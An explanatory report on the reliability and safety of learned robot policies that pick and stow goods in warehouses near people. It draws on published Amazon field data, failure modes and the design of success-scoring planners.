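# Safety and Reliability of Learned Robot Policies Working Near People in Warehouses

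## Learned robot policies in warehouses and the people around them

Warehouse robots store, fetch, pack and sort goods in places such as the fulfilment centres of online retailers. Traditional industrial robots repeat motions that an engineer has programmed in advance, which works well when every part has the same shape and arrives in the same spot. Warehouse goods vary in both shape and position. One large building can hold more than a million different products, and new ones arrive all the time. So the robot arms that handle individual items now rely on models trained on data to find an item, choose where to grip it and, in some newer systems, produce the whole motion. A robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what it senses into what it does next. Engineers train a *learned policy* on data instead of writing it by hand.

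These robots work in buildings with many people. Amazon has well over a million robots and roughly as many operations employees (Koetsier, 2026, *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*). Most of the robots move shelves, pods or packages, as btw.media points out, while those that pick and stow individual items do a narrower job and leave the difficult cases to people.

### The jobs

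Picking means taking an ordered item out of storage, and stowing means putting new stock in. Amazon keeps much of its stock in *pods*, fabric bookcases that mobile robots carry to stations at the edge of the storage area. Amazon says the compartments are about a foot square and hold up to ten items each. Elastic bands across the front keep items from falling out while the pod moves, but they also make it harder to reach inside.

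*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports that people at Amazon stow items by hand more than 14 billion times a year, and describes a robot for the same job. One person checks incoming goods for damage, sets aside what the robot can't take (liquids, for example) and feeds three workcells. A *workcell* is the bounded area in which a robot and its conveyors, racks and sensors operate. The robot's *gripper*, the tool at the end of its arm, has two paddles with small built-in conveyor belts and a thin aluminium plank that pushes aside items already on the shelf. The design target is to stow 80% of all items, at 300 an hour, for more than 20 hours a day.

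Further along, Amazon's Robin arms use suction cups to lift parcels from heaps one at a time and feed them to a sorting system. Stretch, a mobile arm from Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy cartons from trailers onto a conveyor. *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain's 2026 survey for the research group Epoch AI, notes that an employee must first bring Stretch to the right place. Goods travel around the building in open plastic boxes called *totes*. At the logistics company GXO's site in Flowery Branch, Georgia, a two-legged robot called Digit lifts totes off mobile robots and sets them on conveyors. It had moved more than 100,000 of them by November, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026).

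### One pick, from order to tote

The best worked example is Amazon's picking robot, because *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes every step. The robot ran in a live warehouse from October 2024 to March 2025, about six hours a day on weekdays, and processed more than 12,000 requests.

Before a request reaches the robot, camera towers around the building photograph the pods, and software uses the pictures to work out which items the robot could remove. An item qualifies if the software can identify it, nothing lies on top of it or in front of it, there is room to lift it over the lip of the compartment and steer it past a metal bar, and it has a surface that a suction cup can hold. Requests for qualifying items go to the robot, and the rest go to stations where people pick.

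A mobile robot then brings the pod. A camera on the picking arm's wrist takes a picture that shows where the elastic bands run and how much space there is behind them. A second arm slides a hook under the bands and lifts them with a force of up to 70 newtons (about the weight of a 7 kg load), and the camera takes another picture. A neural network called a segmentation model traces the outline of each item in this picture and estimates whether the item lies free, underneath another or behind another. A second network compares the outlined items with reference photographs of the products on record for that compartment, and a matching algorithm assigns products to outlines to identify the target.

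Software then looks for flat patches on the target and generates about 1,000 candidate positions for the suction cup. It discards those that would cause a collision or risk touching a neighbouring item, and ranks the rest by criteria that engineers wrote: even contact all round the cup, good alignment with the surface, and closeness to the middle of the object. The arm attaches the cup, moves the item to the centre of the compartment, lifts it over the lip and pulls it out. Meanwhile, the camera updates the position of every item in the compartment ten times a second. If the cup loses its hold, the software computes a new grip at the item's new position and the arm tries again. If a neighbouring item starts to slide out as well, the arm puts everything back.

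The item drops onto a conveyor that has risen to just below the compartment, with a folding plate to close the gap. The conveyor carries it to another arm, which places it in one of six totes wherever a depth image shows room. Full totes go to packing. When the software can't find a workable plan, it releases the pod and the request goes to a person.

### Modular systems and end-to-end policies

Vulcan Pick is a *modular* system, a chain of separate parts, only some of which are learned. The learned parts outline the items, identify them and help decide which ones qualify. Engineers wrote the motions and the grip scoring.

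Amazon's stowing robot has a similar structure, but more of its judgement is learned. Some models estimate depth and outline items through the elastic bands, and others predict how likely a given manoeuvre is to succeed. Engineers built the fixed set of manoeuvres, which includes a sideways sweep that squeezes soft goods together. The arm's route from conveyor to shelf also starts from a table of about 300,000 precomputed trajectories.

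Robin chooses picks using a model trained on production data to estimate the chance that a proposed pick will work, as described in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023). The system ranks the candidates by that estimate, and a separate step then checks the best ones for collisions. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) describes a successor that adjusts the candidate picks to raise their predicted success, instead of only choosing among them. It was tested on 2 million picks.

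An *end-to-end* policy replaces the chain with one learned model that turns sensor readings into motions. The best-known kind is the *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, which Anthropic describes as a pretrained policy that maps camera images and an instruction directly to arm movements. Many such policies output an *action chunk*, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out fully or partly before the model produces the next chunk.

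Engineers commonly train these policies *by demonstration*. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control hundreds of times, and the engineers train a model on the recordings, as an interviewee explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Engineers don't have to write down what a good grip is, but this also means there is no written rule to inspect afterwards.

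Park and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. They improved Vulcan Pick by repeatedly fixing its most common failure, but they expect this method to help less as the remaining failures become rarer and more unusual. Learned motion policies seemed promising because, in early tests on real robots, they matched the success rate of hand-written motions and also recovered from some near-failures, such as when the target was at the bottom of a stack. But an engineer can often find and fix a bug in a hand-written routine, whereas a learned policy has to be retrained on the failure without losing what it already did well.

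The two designs also differ in where engineers can add a check, which matters to anyone standing nearby. In a modular chain, they can put one between choosing a grip and moving the arm, as with Robin's collision check. An end-to-end policy outputs the movement directly, so a check has to work on that output.

Rivière and Denain found in February 2026 that pretrained models had become the default in research on robot manipulation, but that the tasks companies had deployed robots for, including warehouse picking, were simpler ones where purpose-built systems already worked well. They discuss an hour-long uncut demonstration in which a humanoid from the company Figure sorted parcels at about a quarter of a worker's speed, but they knew of no real-world deployment of it. VLAs have since reached at least one factory floor. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial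 Packaging Task* (2026) reports on a policy that moved bags from a bin of 30 into a package box, with a limit of one minute per bag. This trial was much smaller than the one Hudson and colleagues report, in which their robot made half a million stows. Most of the field evidence on learned warehouse robots therefore concerns modular systems, and it's unclear how much of it applies to VLAs.

### How close people come

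People work at three levels of closeness to these robots. In a *fenced cell*, people stay out while the robot runs, and conveyors or pods carry goods across the boundary. In other areas, people *enter only to fix faults*. On a *shared floor*, people and robots routinely use the same space.

Amazon's Vulcan belongs in the first group, although the company's statement that it "works alongside humans" at its sites in Spokane, Washington, and Hamburg, Germany, might suggest otherwise. Rivière and Denain write that it operates in a "humanless zone". These descriptions can both be true, because employees pick and stow elsewhere in the same building and a person works at the feeding end of the stowing robot's line, but nobody works within reach of the arms.

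That holds while the robot is running normally. Hudson and colleagues list the interruptions that require a person: clearing a jam, restarting a subsystem, or jogging the robot (moving it under manual control). In its introduction to Vulcan, Amazon mentions job categories for people who look after robots, including robotic floor monitor and on-site reliability maintenance engineer. So the second degree of closeness often arises when something goes wrong in a fenced cell, and how frequently that happens depends on how well the robot works.

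Amazon already has robots working in open areas around people, but the standard example, Proteus, moves carts and doesn't reach into shelves. It hauls loads of nearly 900 pounds (about 400 kg).

Digit, from the American company Agility, is the most advanced commercial case of a robot that handles goods among people. The models now at work stand behind barriers. An Agility interviewee in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* describes these as about waist high and compares them to the lines on a factory floor that people shouldn't cross. Barriers take up room, and at the launch of Digit 5 on September 15, 2026, Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, argued that no customer can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). Agility designed the new model to work near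 people without barriers, by stopping or sitting down when somebody comes too close. It weighs 284 pounds (129 kg) and can carry 50 pounds (23 kg).

Digit 5 is not yet working at customer sites. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that early access starts in mid-2027, with wider availability late that year. In March 2026 Agility still said it was on track to deliver a "cooperatively safe" humanoid, its term for one that can work close to people, within the year. Agility has nine customer facilities, including sites of GXO, the parts maker Schaeffler and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm, along with about $300 million in multi-year orders and more than 65,000 hours of operation. Those hours come from the earlier models, which had to stay behind barriers, so they are decent evidence that Digit can move totes but almost no evidence of how it behaves when people walk past.

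GXO has a second, larger plan with another American company, Apptronik, maker of the Apollo humanoid. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, November 16, 2026) reports that expanded trials in working warehouses are due to begin in 2027. A first deployment in North America would follow late that year, with up to 1,000 robots over four years. All of it depends on whether the robots meet agreed targets for performance, safety and operations, so the 1,000 shouldn't be counted as deployed robots.

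### Reliability and safety

Reliability is how often the robot completes its task and how long it runs without help, while safety is about whether anyone gets hurt. The two are easy to confuse because "it works" can mean either.

A robot's success rate does not show whether it is safe. A robot that stops every ten minutes, holds its load still and waits would stop 120 times in a 20-hour day. It would be very unreliable, but if a worker can restart it from a screen outside the fence, it endangers nobody. Another robot might never miss a pick but swing its load through a walkway on every cycle. Its success rate would be 100%, and it would eventually hit someone. A manager who looked only at success rates would buy the second robot. Similarly, Vulcan Pick's success on about 91% of attempted extractions is a measure of reliability and cannot establish that the system is safe or unsafe.

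Safety and reliability do affect each other, though. If a worker had to walk into the first robot's cell to restart it, the 120 harmless stops would become 120 occasions a day when a person stands within reach of a machine that has just failed. A robot that leaves work undone can also move risk to people without anyone entering its cell. Amazon built Vulcan partly because employees need ladders to reach the upper parts of the pods, so the stowing robot gives priority to overhead shelves. Each top-shelf item it fails to stow may put someone back on a ladder.

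Protective stops also influence motion planning. Hudson and colleagues had to plan the combined motion of the arm and gantry carefully, because abrupt accelerations would trigger a stop, and each stop reduces working time.

*Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) distinguishes failed picks by their consequences. If the item is still in the tote and undamaged, the robot tries again and loses a few seconds. If the item has fallen on the floor, it may obstruct nearby robots, or a person may have to go in and fetch it.

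## How robots fail when they pick and stow goods

An *unproductive cycle* is a failed attempt that wastes time but leaves the goods undamaged and under the robot's control. A *defect* is a failed attempt that leaves a problem to fix, such as an item on the floor, a crushed box or the wrong product in a customer's tote. A *hazard* is anything that could injure somebody. These categories don't form a scale from mild to severe, because most defects endanger no one and a robot can be a hazard even when all its picks succeed.

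The same physical mistake can also have different outcomes. If a soft toy catches on the edge of a compartment, it may stay in the gripper, fall inside the fence, or fall where somebody is about to walk.

### What goes wrong physically

Some failures happen before the robot touches anything. The robot makes no attempt if its software can't identify the item, detects that it is underneath another one, or finds no grip that the arm can reach without hitting something. The goods are undamaged, but a mobile robot has carried the pod to the station for nothing. Park and colleagues warn that the extra trip to a manual station could add to congestion on the warehouse floor.

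In a missed grasp, the arm reaches the item but doesn't get hold of it. With a suction cup, the usual reason is a poor seal. A pump lowers the air pressure inside the cup, and the higher pressure outside pushes the cup and the item together. The greatest straight pull the cup can resist is roughly

F = Δp × A

where Δp is the pressure difference and A is the area inside the seal. Take a cup 4 cm across, with the pressure inside half an atmosphere below normal. It can resist about 64 newtons, the weight of a 6.5 kg load. A cup 2 cm across has a quarter of the area, so it manages only 16 newtons.

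Suction cups have trouble gripping narrow faces. Items in a pod often stand like books on a shelf, with their narrowest side to the front. A cup small enough to fit on that side has little area to pull with, and a larger one hangs over the edge and doesn't seal. An irregular face may have enough area, but air leaks in under the rim at any ridge, curve or crease, and the pressure difference (Δp) holding the item falls. A soft cup can bend to fit a slightly tilted surface (Vulcan Pick's software considers approach angles up to 15 degrees off the ideal), but it can't follow a deep fold in a plastic bag.

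In a slip, the grip holds at first and then lets go. The formula above describes a pull straight away from the surface, which is roughly what happens when a robot lifts a parcel from above. A robot that picks from a shelf holds the item by its front, so the weight acts sideways across the suction cup and tends to peel the cup off. *Practical Insights on Grasp Strategies for Mobile Manipulation in the Wild* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the suction tool on a shopping robot could lift about 6 kg vertically but hold only about 2 kg against a sideways load.

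A robot with a suction tool on one arm and a two-fingered gripper on the other picked goods in an unmodified grocery store in California after closing time. It put the right item in its basket in 61% of 335 picks. Of the failures with the suction tool, 46% involved goods that were too heavy, too bulky or otherwise unsuitable, and in another 11% the item fell off on the way to the basket. Many bags were porous or too soft for the suction tool to seal against, or so heavy that they came off at once. The gripper dropped nothing on the way to the basket, but 39% of its failures happened because the target moved unexpectedly, and 24% because a neighbouring item got in the way. The 61% success rate is a poor guide to performance in warehouses, since this robot also had to drive around and open fridge doors, but Amazon reports the same suction problems.

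Robots pull out several items at once mainly when picking from shelves. As the robot pulls an item forward, friction drags its neighbours along, and only friction and a low lip keep them on the shelf. In a box, gravity holds the other items down while the robot lifts one out. Some items on shelves are so unstable that they fall out when the elastic bands open.

A better grip doesn't necessarily keep a robot from picking up several items at once. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* reports a week-long trial of about 17,000 attempts using a model that scores candidate picks. The model reduced mispicks by an estimated 38% and *amnesty*, Amazon's word for items that fall on the floor, by 41%, but multiple picks by only 2%. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* offers the hypothesis that stronger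 picks make it more likely that two packages come up together.

A robot can pick the wrong item because it misidentifies the item or because it aims badly. Park and colleagues mention black earbuds and white earbuds stored in the same compartment in nearly identical packaging. In other cases, the software chose the right item but the suction cup attached to the one next to it.

Robots can damage goods by pulling, squeezing or dropping them. Suction from above can pull a box apart, or crease a book by lifting it by the cover. Two-piece shoeboxes are a well-known problem because the lid comes away in the gripper. Pressing too hard can do as much harm. *How Force Enters Matters* (2026) describes a suction robot that handles cases of battery cells, for which the contact force must stay below 15 newtons. The stack is so stiff that each extra millimetre of travel adds about 5 newtons, so the arm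 reaches the limit within 3 mm of first contact.

In a failed insertion, the stowing equivalent of a missed grasp, the item hits the lip, a wall, a band or another item and doesn't go in. The cameras can't see much at this stage, so the robot relies on force and position sensors, whose readings are hard to interpret with soft goods. If the robot's plank pushes against a rigid box, the force jumps within a millimetre or so, and the software can detect where the box begins. If it pushes against a bag of clothes, the force rises gradually over several centimetres, and no single reading marks the moment of contact or shows how much further the bag will give. Hudson and colleagues found that soft items can also fold around the plank, which makes it hard to tell when the plank has reached the compartment wall.

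The check on whether an item has left the gripper has a similar weakness. It compares the gap between the two paddles with the item's known width, but for items 2 mm thick or less, flex in the paddles hides the difference. The sensors also failed to detect a problem with a soft toy in a plastic bag. The toy caught on the compartment as the conveyor belts pushed it out, then sagged, slid along the edge and fell. It compressed so easily that the sensors registered very little.

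### What happened to 6,561 picking requests

Between January and March 2025, the warehouse's software assigned 6,561 requests to Vulcan Pick. People labelled the attempts, so the counts don't depend on the robot's own success detection. The table shows what happened to the requests at each stage.

| Step | Requests reaching it | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment to the robot | 6,561 | 41 to system failures, 24 with no plan for opening the bands |
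| Opening the elastic bands | 6,496 | 93 |
| Planning the pick | 6,403 | 1,246 |
| Extracting the item | 5,157 | 467 |
| Item on the conveyor | 4,690 | |

The headline success rate of 91% is per extraction attempted (4,690 of 5,157). The robot completed about 71% of all 6,561 requests. For three quarters of the requests it didn't complete, it never attempted an extraction.

Even 71% is a favourable figure, because an earlier check had already removed most of the requests that the robot couldn't handle. Without that check, planning failed for more than 60% of requests. The count also ends at the conveyor, before the second arm has put the item in a tote, a step that Park and colleagues consider less risky. Amazon's *Introducing Vulcan* reports that the robot can handle about three quarters of the company's products, but this is a share of the catalogue and can't be compared with the other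 figures.

Success per attempt and success per request can move in opposite directions. If the robot had attempted all 1,246 picks for which it had no plan, and half of them had worked, it would have completed 81% of requests instead of 71%, but its success rate per attempt would have dropped from 91% to 83%. It would also have disturbed the goods in several hundred more failed attempts. An engineer can therefore raise the success rate per attempt by making the robot more cautious, but this leaves more work for people.

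The 1,246 requests without a plan are 19% of the total. In 8% of all requests, the software found no grip that was free of collisions and unlikely to fail, often because the item had a narrow side to the front. In 7%, the item was underneath or behind another. In 3%, the software couldn't identify the item with enough confidence, sometimes because it wasn't visible at all. (The rounded figures don't quite add up to 19%.)

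Missed picks account for 308 of the failed extractions. Apart from weak suction, the main cause was items hitting the metal bar, the lip or the bands on the way out. Items nearly as tall as their compartment are especially difficult because the arm has to lift them over the lip with hardly any room above. The lip then pushes them back into the compartment and off the suction cup.

Another 121 failures were multiple picks, 20 were items that fell outside the conveyor, 16 were wrong items and 7 were damaged items. The labels add up to 472, five more than the number of failures, presumably because a few attempts went wrong in two ways. A missed pick that leaves the item in its compartment is an unproductive cycle, while the other 164 labels describe defects, about 3 for every 100 attempted extractions.

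Only 0.4% of attempts ended with an item outside the conveyor. In earlier experiments, items often picked up speed as they left the compartment and fell to the floor. The engineers considered adding fingers to the suction tool or changing the motion, but instead put a conveyor directly underneath. The items that still end up outside it mostly bounce off because the arm pulled them out fast and dropped them from too high up. Seven damaged items are too few to rank the causes of damage, but Park and colleagues identify the hook that lifts the elastic bands as a main source of severe damage, because it pulls hard and an item is sometimes in its path.

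### What happened in 100,000 stows

The figures for Amazon's stowing robot cover far more attempts. People checked the outcome of each of the latest 100,000 attempts. Of these, 85.86% succeeded, 9.31% were unproductive cycles and 4.83% were defects. Most of the defects were items that ended up on the floor, which happened in 3.77% of all attempts. Damage accounted for 0.24%, and the remaining 0.82% were other defects, such as items left hanging out of the compartment and bands that didn't close properly.

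The result depends heavily on how the robot fits the item in. In a *direct insert*, it puts the item into an existing gap, either upright or flat on top of other items. In a *bin sweep*, it slides the plank in beside the wall and pushes the other items together to create a gap.

| | Direct inserts and stacking | Bin sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 79,800 | about 20,200 |
| Successful | 90.72% | 66.67% |
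| Unproductive | 5.68% | 23.66% |
| Defect | 3.60% | 9.68% |
| Average time if successful | 10.9 s | 13.7 s |
| Average time if unproductive | 18.2 s | 19.7 s |

Sweeps were a fifth of the attempts but led to half of the unproductive cycles and two fifths of the defects. Part of this difference arises because the robot uses direct inserts first and turns to sweeps when the easy gaps have gone, so it tries sweeps in harder compartments. Doing without sweeps would reduce failures but leave the pods emptier, and each pod change takes about six seconds, during which the robot can't stow. Some unproductive cycles therefore result from risks taken deliberately. Hudson and colleagues expect unproductive cycles to continue in a mature system, at around 3% instead of 9%.

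Direct inserts usually fail because of a small calibration error or because the item's shape or angle differs slightly from what the software assumed. Sweeps mostly fail at the start, when the plank can't get in between the wall and an item leaning against it. The robot tries to push the item further back, which doesn't work if the item is long and rigid. The next most important problem is that the sweep creates less space than the cameras suggested. In one case, part of a blister pack was hidden below the lip, and the ripples in its clear plastic made the other items jam as the plank compressed them. Camera-based estimates of the space were 36 mm too low on average, with a standard deviation of 40 mm. If these errors follow a bell curve, there would still be less room than predicted in nearly one case in five.

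Items most often fall to the floor because an elastic band is still partly in the way, which happened in 4.8% of stows and caused 19% of the falls. A caught band can snap back and throw the item out after the gripper has let go. These percentages imply that about 15% of stows with a band in the way ended with something on the floor, against about 3% of the others. The robot attempted these stows anyway, which made sense for speed because 60% of them succeeded and the attempt took only one to four extra seconds. Hudson and colleagues write that this practice has to change before the system is used more widely.

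The other falls have much the same causes as unproductive cycles, either too little space or an item that hasn't gone in properly, but the robot doesn't detect the problem and lets go. In many cases, detecting it in time would have limited the failure to a few lost seconds. Thin and soft goods often fall because the problem isn't detected in time.

More than a quarter of the damage came from falls. Books damaged during insertion accounted for 14%, typically when the pages caught on a neighbouring item and folded back. Crushed lightweight boxes made up 10%, because the gripper squeezed everything with the same 80 newtons. The plank caused 6%. A lower grip force would probably prevent the crushed boxes. Damage to books is harder to prevent, because an overlap of a few millimetres is enough to bend a page.

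In March 2025, the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. At that speed and with these success rates, one robot makes about 260 attempts an hour and drops about ten items on the floor, which would be nearly 200 over a 20-hour day. Vulcan Pick dropped items outside its conveyor at about a tenth of that rate. The comparison is rough because picking and stowing are different tasks. The stowing robot also has no conveyor under the compartment to catch falling items.

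Engineers wrote the motions in both systems. In the 100,000 stows, the system also chose manoeuvres by a simple ranking of past success, and Amazon tested the learned scoring separately. These failures therefore can't show whether learned motion is more or less reliable. They do show that any policy working in the same pods will have to deal with narrow faces, soft bags, lips, bands and neighbouring items.

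### Field reports from 2026

No operator appears to have published outcomes in similar detail since. The most relevant newer figure comes from Nomagic, a Polish company whose robots pick and pack orders. According to *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (Kahn, 2026), the company has deployed a VLA at the Swiss online retailer Brack.Alltron to handle the situations in which its robots most often got stuck and called for help. Nomagic says this roughly halved the number of interventions caused by the robots. It doesn't give the rate before or after, so it's unclear how often the robots still need help.

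Nomagic also acknowledges that its VLAs don't reach 99.9% success on their own. Its older, conventional software runs around the model, catches errors and enforces safety limits. The halving is therefore a result for the combined system, as Amazon's figures are, although the learned part of Nomagic's system does produce motions. Markus Wulfmeier, the company's chief scientist, told Kahn that a robot is often no longer economically viable if it needs a person even once an hour. For a robot that makes 260 attempts an hour, that is about 0.4% of attempts. A stowing robot that fails in 14% of attempts can be useful only because most of its failures don't need a person's immediate attention.

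Siemens's trial of a VLA that packs bags provides the best account of how an end-to-end policy fails on a factory floor. Each transparent bag held a cable and a manual, and the robot had to tuck it into a box beside the product. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* reports that 65% of the failed attempts left some of the bag's contents on top of the product, so the box wouldn't close flat. The robot took several bags at once in 23% of failures, didn't push the bag fully into the box in 15%, and gripped it badly or not at all in another 15%. An attempt could fail in more than one way. Siemens writes only that the final success rates "did not meet expectations". The rounded percentages would fit 13 failures in each of two 30-bag trials, a success rate of about 57%, but this is an inference, not a reported figure.

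These failures are familiar. The cameras can barely make out the edges of transparent bags, so the robot takes two, much as a shelf-picking robot drags out a neighbouring item. The list doesn't include cases where the robot makes no attempt. A modular system's planning step can end without a plan, as it did 1,246 times in Vulcan Pick, whereas an end-to-end policy outputs a movement for every image it receives unless engineers add something to stop it. Situations that would have ended in a harmless "no plan" may then lead to a poor grasp or endless retries.

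Laboratory tests by the robotics company Sereact provide some evidence of this. In *Cortex 2.0*, Aida, Amer and colleagues (2026) compared the company's own model with three other learned policies. They counted how often a person had to step in because the robot had collided with something, kept repeating a movement without making progress, or changed the scene so much that it couldn't continue. In ten runs of sorting 10 to 15 objects from a cardboard box, π0.5, the pretrained policy that Siemens had adapted, needed help 53 times. Its main problem was that it kept retrying failed grasps. In other tasks, screws rolled out of reach, shoes slipped and fell outside the bin, and a push on the wrong side of a shoebox could punch a hole in the cardboard. Sereact's model, which predicts the results of several possible movements before choosing one, needed no help. The tests aren't strong evidence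 that Sereact's model is better, because the company was testing its own product against competitors in a few dozen runs, but they do show some of the ways learned policies fail.

When Amazon's stowing robot drops a thin or soft item, the reason is often that force and position readings are hard to interpret for such goods. The battery robot's failure doesn't depend on difficult goods, and its force reading was clear. Its policy received that reading as an input, and all 100 training demonstrations showed the arm pressing down, stopping at a force between 8 and 15 newtons, and moving back up. On the real robot, the basic version of the policy didn't switch from pressing down to moving up, and the force went past the limit.

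### When a defect becomes a hazard

Amazon's categories describe what happened to the goods, but the danger to people depends mainly on where the object ends up, what is in it and who can get there.

An item that falls on the floor inside a fenced cell endangers nobody while the robot is running and the gate is shut. It becomes a trip hazard once somebody goes in, and they may go in to retrieve it. On a walkway, a fallen item is a hazard as soon as it lands. How long it stays there matters more than how it fell, so an operator who finds out within seconds has a much smaller problem than one who relies on the next passer-by to notice it.

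Where an item falls isn't always obvious from the robot's records, either. An item left hanging out of its compartment counts among the 0.82% of "other" outcomes and is still on the shelf when the robot finishes. A mobile robot then drives the pod away, so if the item falls, it falls somewhere in the storage area, minutes or hours later.

The danger from a leaking bottle depends on its contents. A cracked bottle of water and a cracked bottle of drain cleaner each count as one damaged item, and both can make a floor slippery, but the drain cleaner can also burn the hands of the person who unpacks the tote. The simplest protection is to keep such goods away from the robot. The person who feeds the line at Amazon's stowing robot removes liquids, and Huang and colleagues excluded 236 of the 959 products in their store for being made of glass. Not every robot has such a rule, since glass bottles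 and a detergent bottle are among the difficult items in Amazon's suction-picking data. If a bottle has only a hairline crack, the system may record a success because the suction cup holds and the bottle arrives in the right tote, and the leak starts later, on the way to packing.

A lithium-ion cell crushed by a robot can catch fire, sometimes long after the robot has put it down, when it may be stacked with hundreds of others. *How Force Enters Matters* treats excessive force as a risk to the product, which is reasonable for a single dented cell but leaves out the risk of fire.

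A box that falls from a height can injure someone below. The top rows of Amazon's pods are about eight feet (2.4 m) up, and Vulcan Pick handles items of up to 2.27 kg. The heaviest of these would hit the floor with about 54 joules, as much as a 5.5 kg weight dropped from one metre. It would hit the head of a person 1.7 m tall with about 16 joules. A T-shirt from the same shelf would be harmless. The fence keeps people out from under the arm, and the stowing software has a rule against putting heavy items high up in the pod. Both reduce the risk without making the robot any better at holding things. The rule also protects people who later pick from that pod by hand, far from any robot.

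The T-shirt and the 2 kg box each count as one item on the floor in the published figures. The 3.77% figure therefore can't be converted into a risk of injury, and a robot that drops fewer items isn't necessarily safer if the ones it still drops are heavy or land outside the fence. Estimating the risk would require the operator to record the weight and contents of each fallen item, where it came to rest, and how often people pass that spot.

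## Why learned policies choose wrong actions

Many of these failures start when the robot chooses one action over alternatives such as gripping the parcel somewhere else, trying another compartment or leaving the item to a person. In Amazon's systems, a learned score often decides between options that engineers have defined, whereas an end-to-end policy generates the movement itself. A score can predict well and still lead to bad actions if it leaves out something that matters. An end-to-end policy's small errors can take it into situations that its training data doesn't cover.

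### Scoring picks by predicted success

The software that controls Amazon's Robin arms generates several candidate picks for each package in a heap. Each pick specifies a point on the package, an angle for the tool and which of the tool's eight suction cups to switch on. Checking every candidate for collisions would take too long, so the software checks them in order and the robot carries out the first one that passes. That order therefore largely determines which pick the robot makes.

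Amazon's engineers began with hand-written rules for the order in which a robot arm picks packages from a heap. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) explain in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* how each rule went wrong. Taking the largest package first fails when a small one is lying on top of it. Taking the package with the highest surface first fails when one end sticks out of the heap and the rest is buried. Taking the least covered package first depends on the cameras detecting every overlap correctly, and the arm may not be able to reach that package.

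The learned score that replaced these rules comes from a model trained on about 395,000 picks in Amazon's warehouses. Failures made up 15% of the training set, far more than their natural share, so that the model had enough examples of them. The model predicts the probability that a pick will succeed from measurements such as the height of the package, the flatness of its surface, the number of cups that would touch it and how squarely they would meet it. In a comparison across the fleet, with about 1.16 million picks for each method, the success rate was 92.3% with the best hand-written rule and 93.7% with the learned score, a 19% reduction in failures.

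The score improved the ranking but was not very good at predicting individual failures. Li and colleagues found that, for picks near the middle of a package, the model scored a successful pick higher than a failed one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many of the errors involved worn suction cups. The model had no input describing the cups' condition, so more training on the same inputs couldn't have enabled it to detect worn ones.

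A score like this can only be used to choose among the picks already on the list. The 2025 successor, described in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, changes the picks. Engineers took 1,000 real picks, shifted and rotated each at random in software, and used the success model to score every version. They then trained a second model to predict which change would raise the score. In use, this second model adjusts a pick in small steps. It might move the cups off a label that could tear, or far enough across a parcel for a third cup to reach the surface.

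Amazon tested this on workcells that resemble those of the live fleet, with a million picks for each method. Missed picks fell by about 20%, from 2.23% to 1.80%, while multiple picks, in which two packages come up together, rose from 0.84% to 0.89%. That is a good trade, with 430 fewer misses and 50 more multiple picks per 100,000 picks. But the success model had learned only from missed picks, so searching for a higher score did nothing to keep multiple picks down.

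The score also treats all misses alike, whether the package stays on the conveyor or lands outside it.

### Why the stowing robot takes more risks when it is slow

Amazon's stowing robot has to weigh the chance of success against time. Hudson and colleagues describe a learned planner that considers every workable combination of item, compartment and manoeuvre, and calculates the number of items per hour the robot can expect to have stowed after trying it:

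expected rate = p × (N + 1) / (T + t₁) + (1 − p) × N / (T + t₀)

Here N is the number of items the robot has stowed in the current period, and T is the time it has spent. The learned part supplies p, the probability that the attempt will succeed, as well as t₁, the time the attempt will take if it succeeds, and t₀, the time it will take if it fails. A success adds one to N and t₁ to T, while a failure only adds t₀ to T.

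In the 100,000 stows, bin sweeps succeeded two-thirds of the time, taking an average of 13.7 seconds when they worked and 19.7 seconds when they didn't. If a robot has stowed 224 items in the past hour, the formula gives 223.7 items an hour with an average sweep, so the sweep would slightly lower its rate. If the robot has stowed only 112 items, the same sweep gives 112.2, a slight improvement. The results differ because a failed sweep wastes about 20 seconds, in which the faster robot would have stowed 1.2 items and the slower one only 0.6. A sweep becomes worthwhile at about an 89% chance of success for the faster robot and 52% for the slower one.

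A robot takes more risks when it falls behind, which usually happens because the arriving pods are nearly full, so it takes those risks when it has the least room. This makes sense if the goal is speed. In a test on one workcell, the learned planner stowed 326 items an hour, compared with 308 for the simpler ranking.

However, the formula has only two outcomes, success and failure. An item that stays in the gripper and an item that falls on the floor both count as failures, and both are penalised only for the time lost. Direct inserts that ended in a defect took 10.2 seconds on average, while unproductive ones took 18.2, partly because the robot has to bring back any item it is still holding. If engineers split failures into these two kinds but still counted only time, the planner would penalise a drop less than an item that stays in the gripper.

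Engineers could add a penalty for each kind of bad outcome. If clearing up a fallen item took two minutes of stowing time, the robot would lose about 7.5 items at 224 an hour, so an attempt with a 4% chance of a drop would carry a penalty of 0.3 items. Setting a penalty for injuries is much harder, because the chance that a fallen item hurts somebody depends on who walks past, and the planner's inputs describe only the item, the compartment and the manoeuvre. Even with a penalty, the planner could still choose a riskier action if it were fast enough.

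The alternative is a constraint, which removes an action from the list before the planner scores it. Hudson and colleagues use constraints for safety, so their planner can't put heavy items high up in a pod, however far behind the robot is. But constraints cover only what engineers choose to rule out. For example, the robot can detect an elastic band that is still in the way, but its software let it attempt those stows because most of them succeeded and trying took little extra time.

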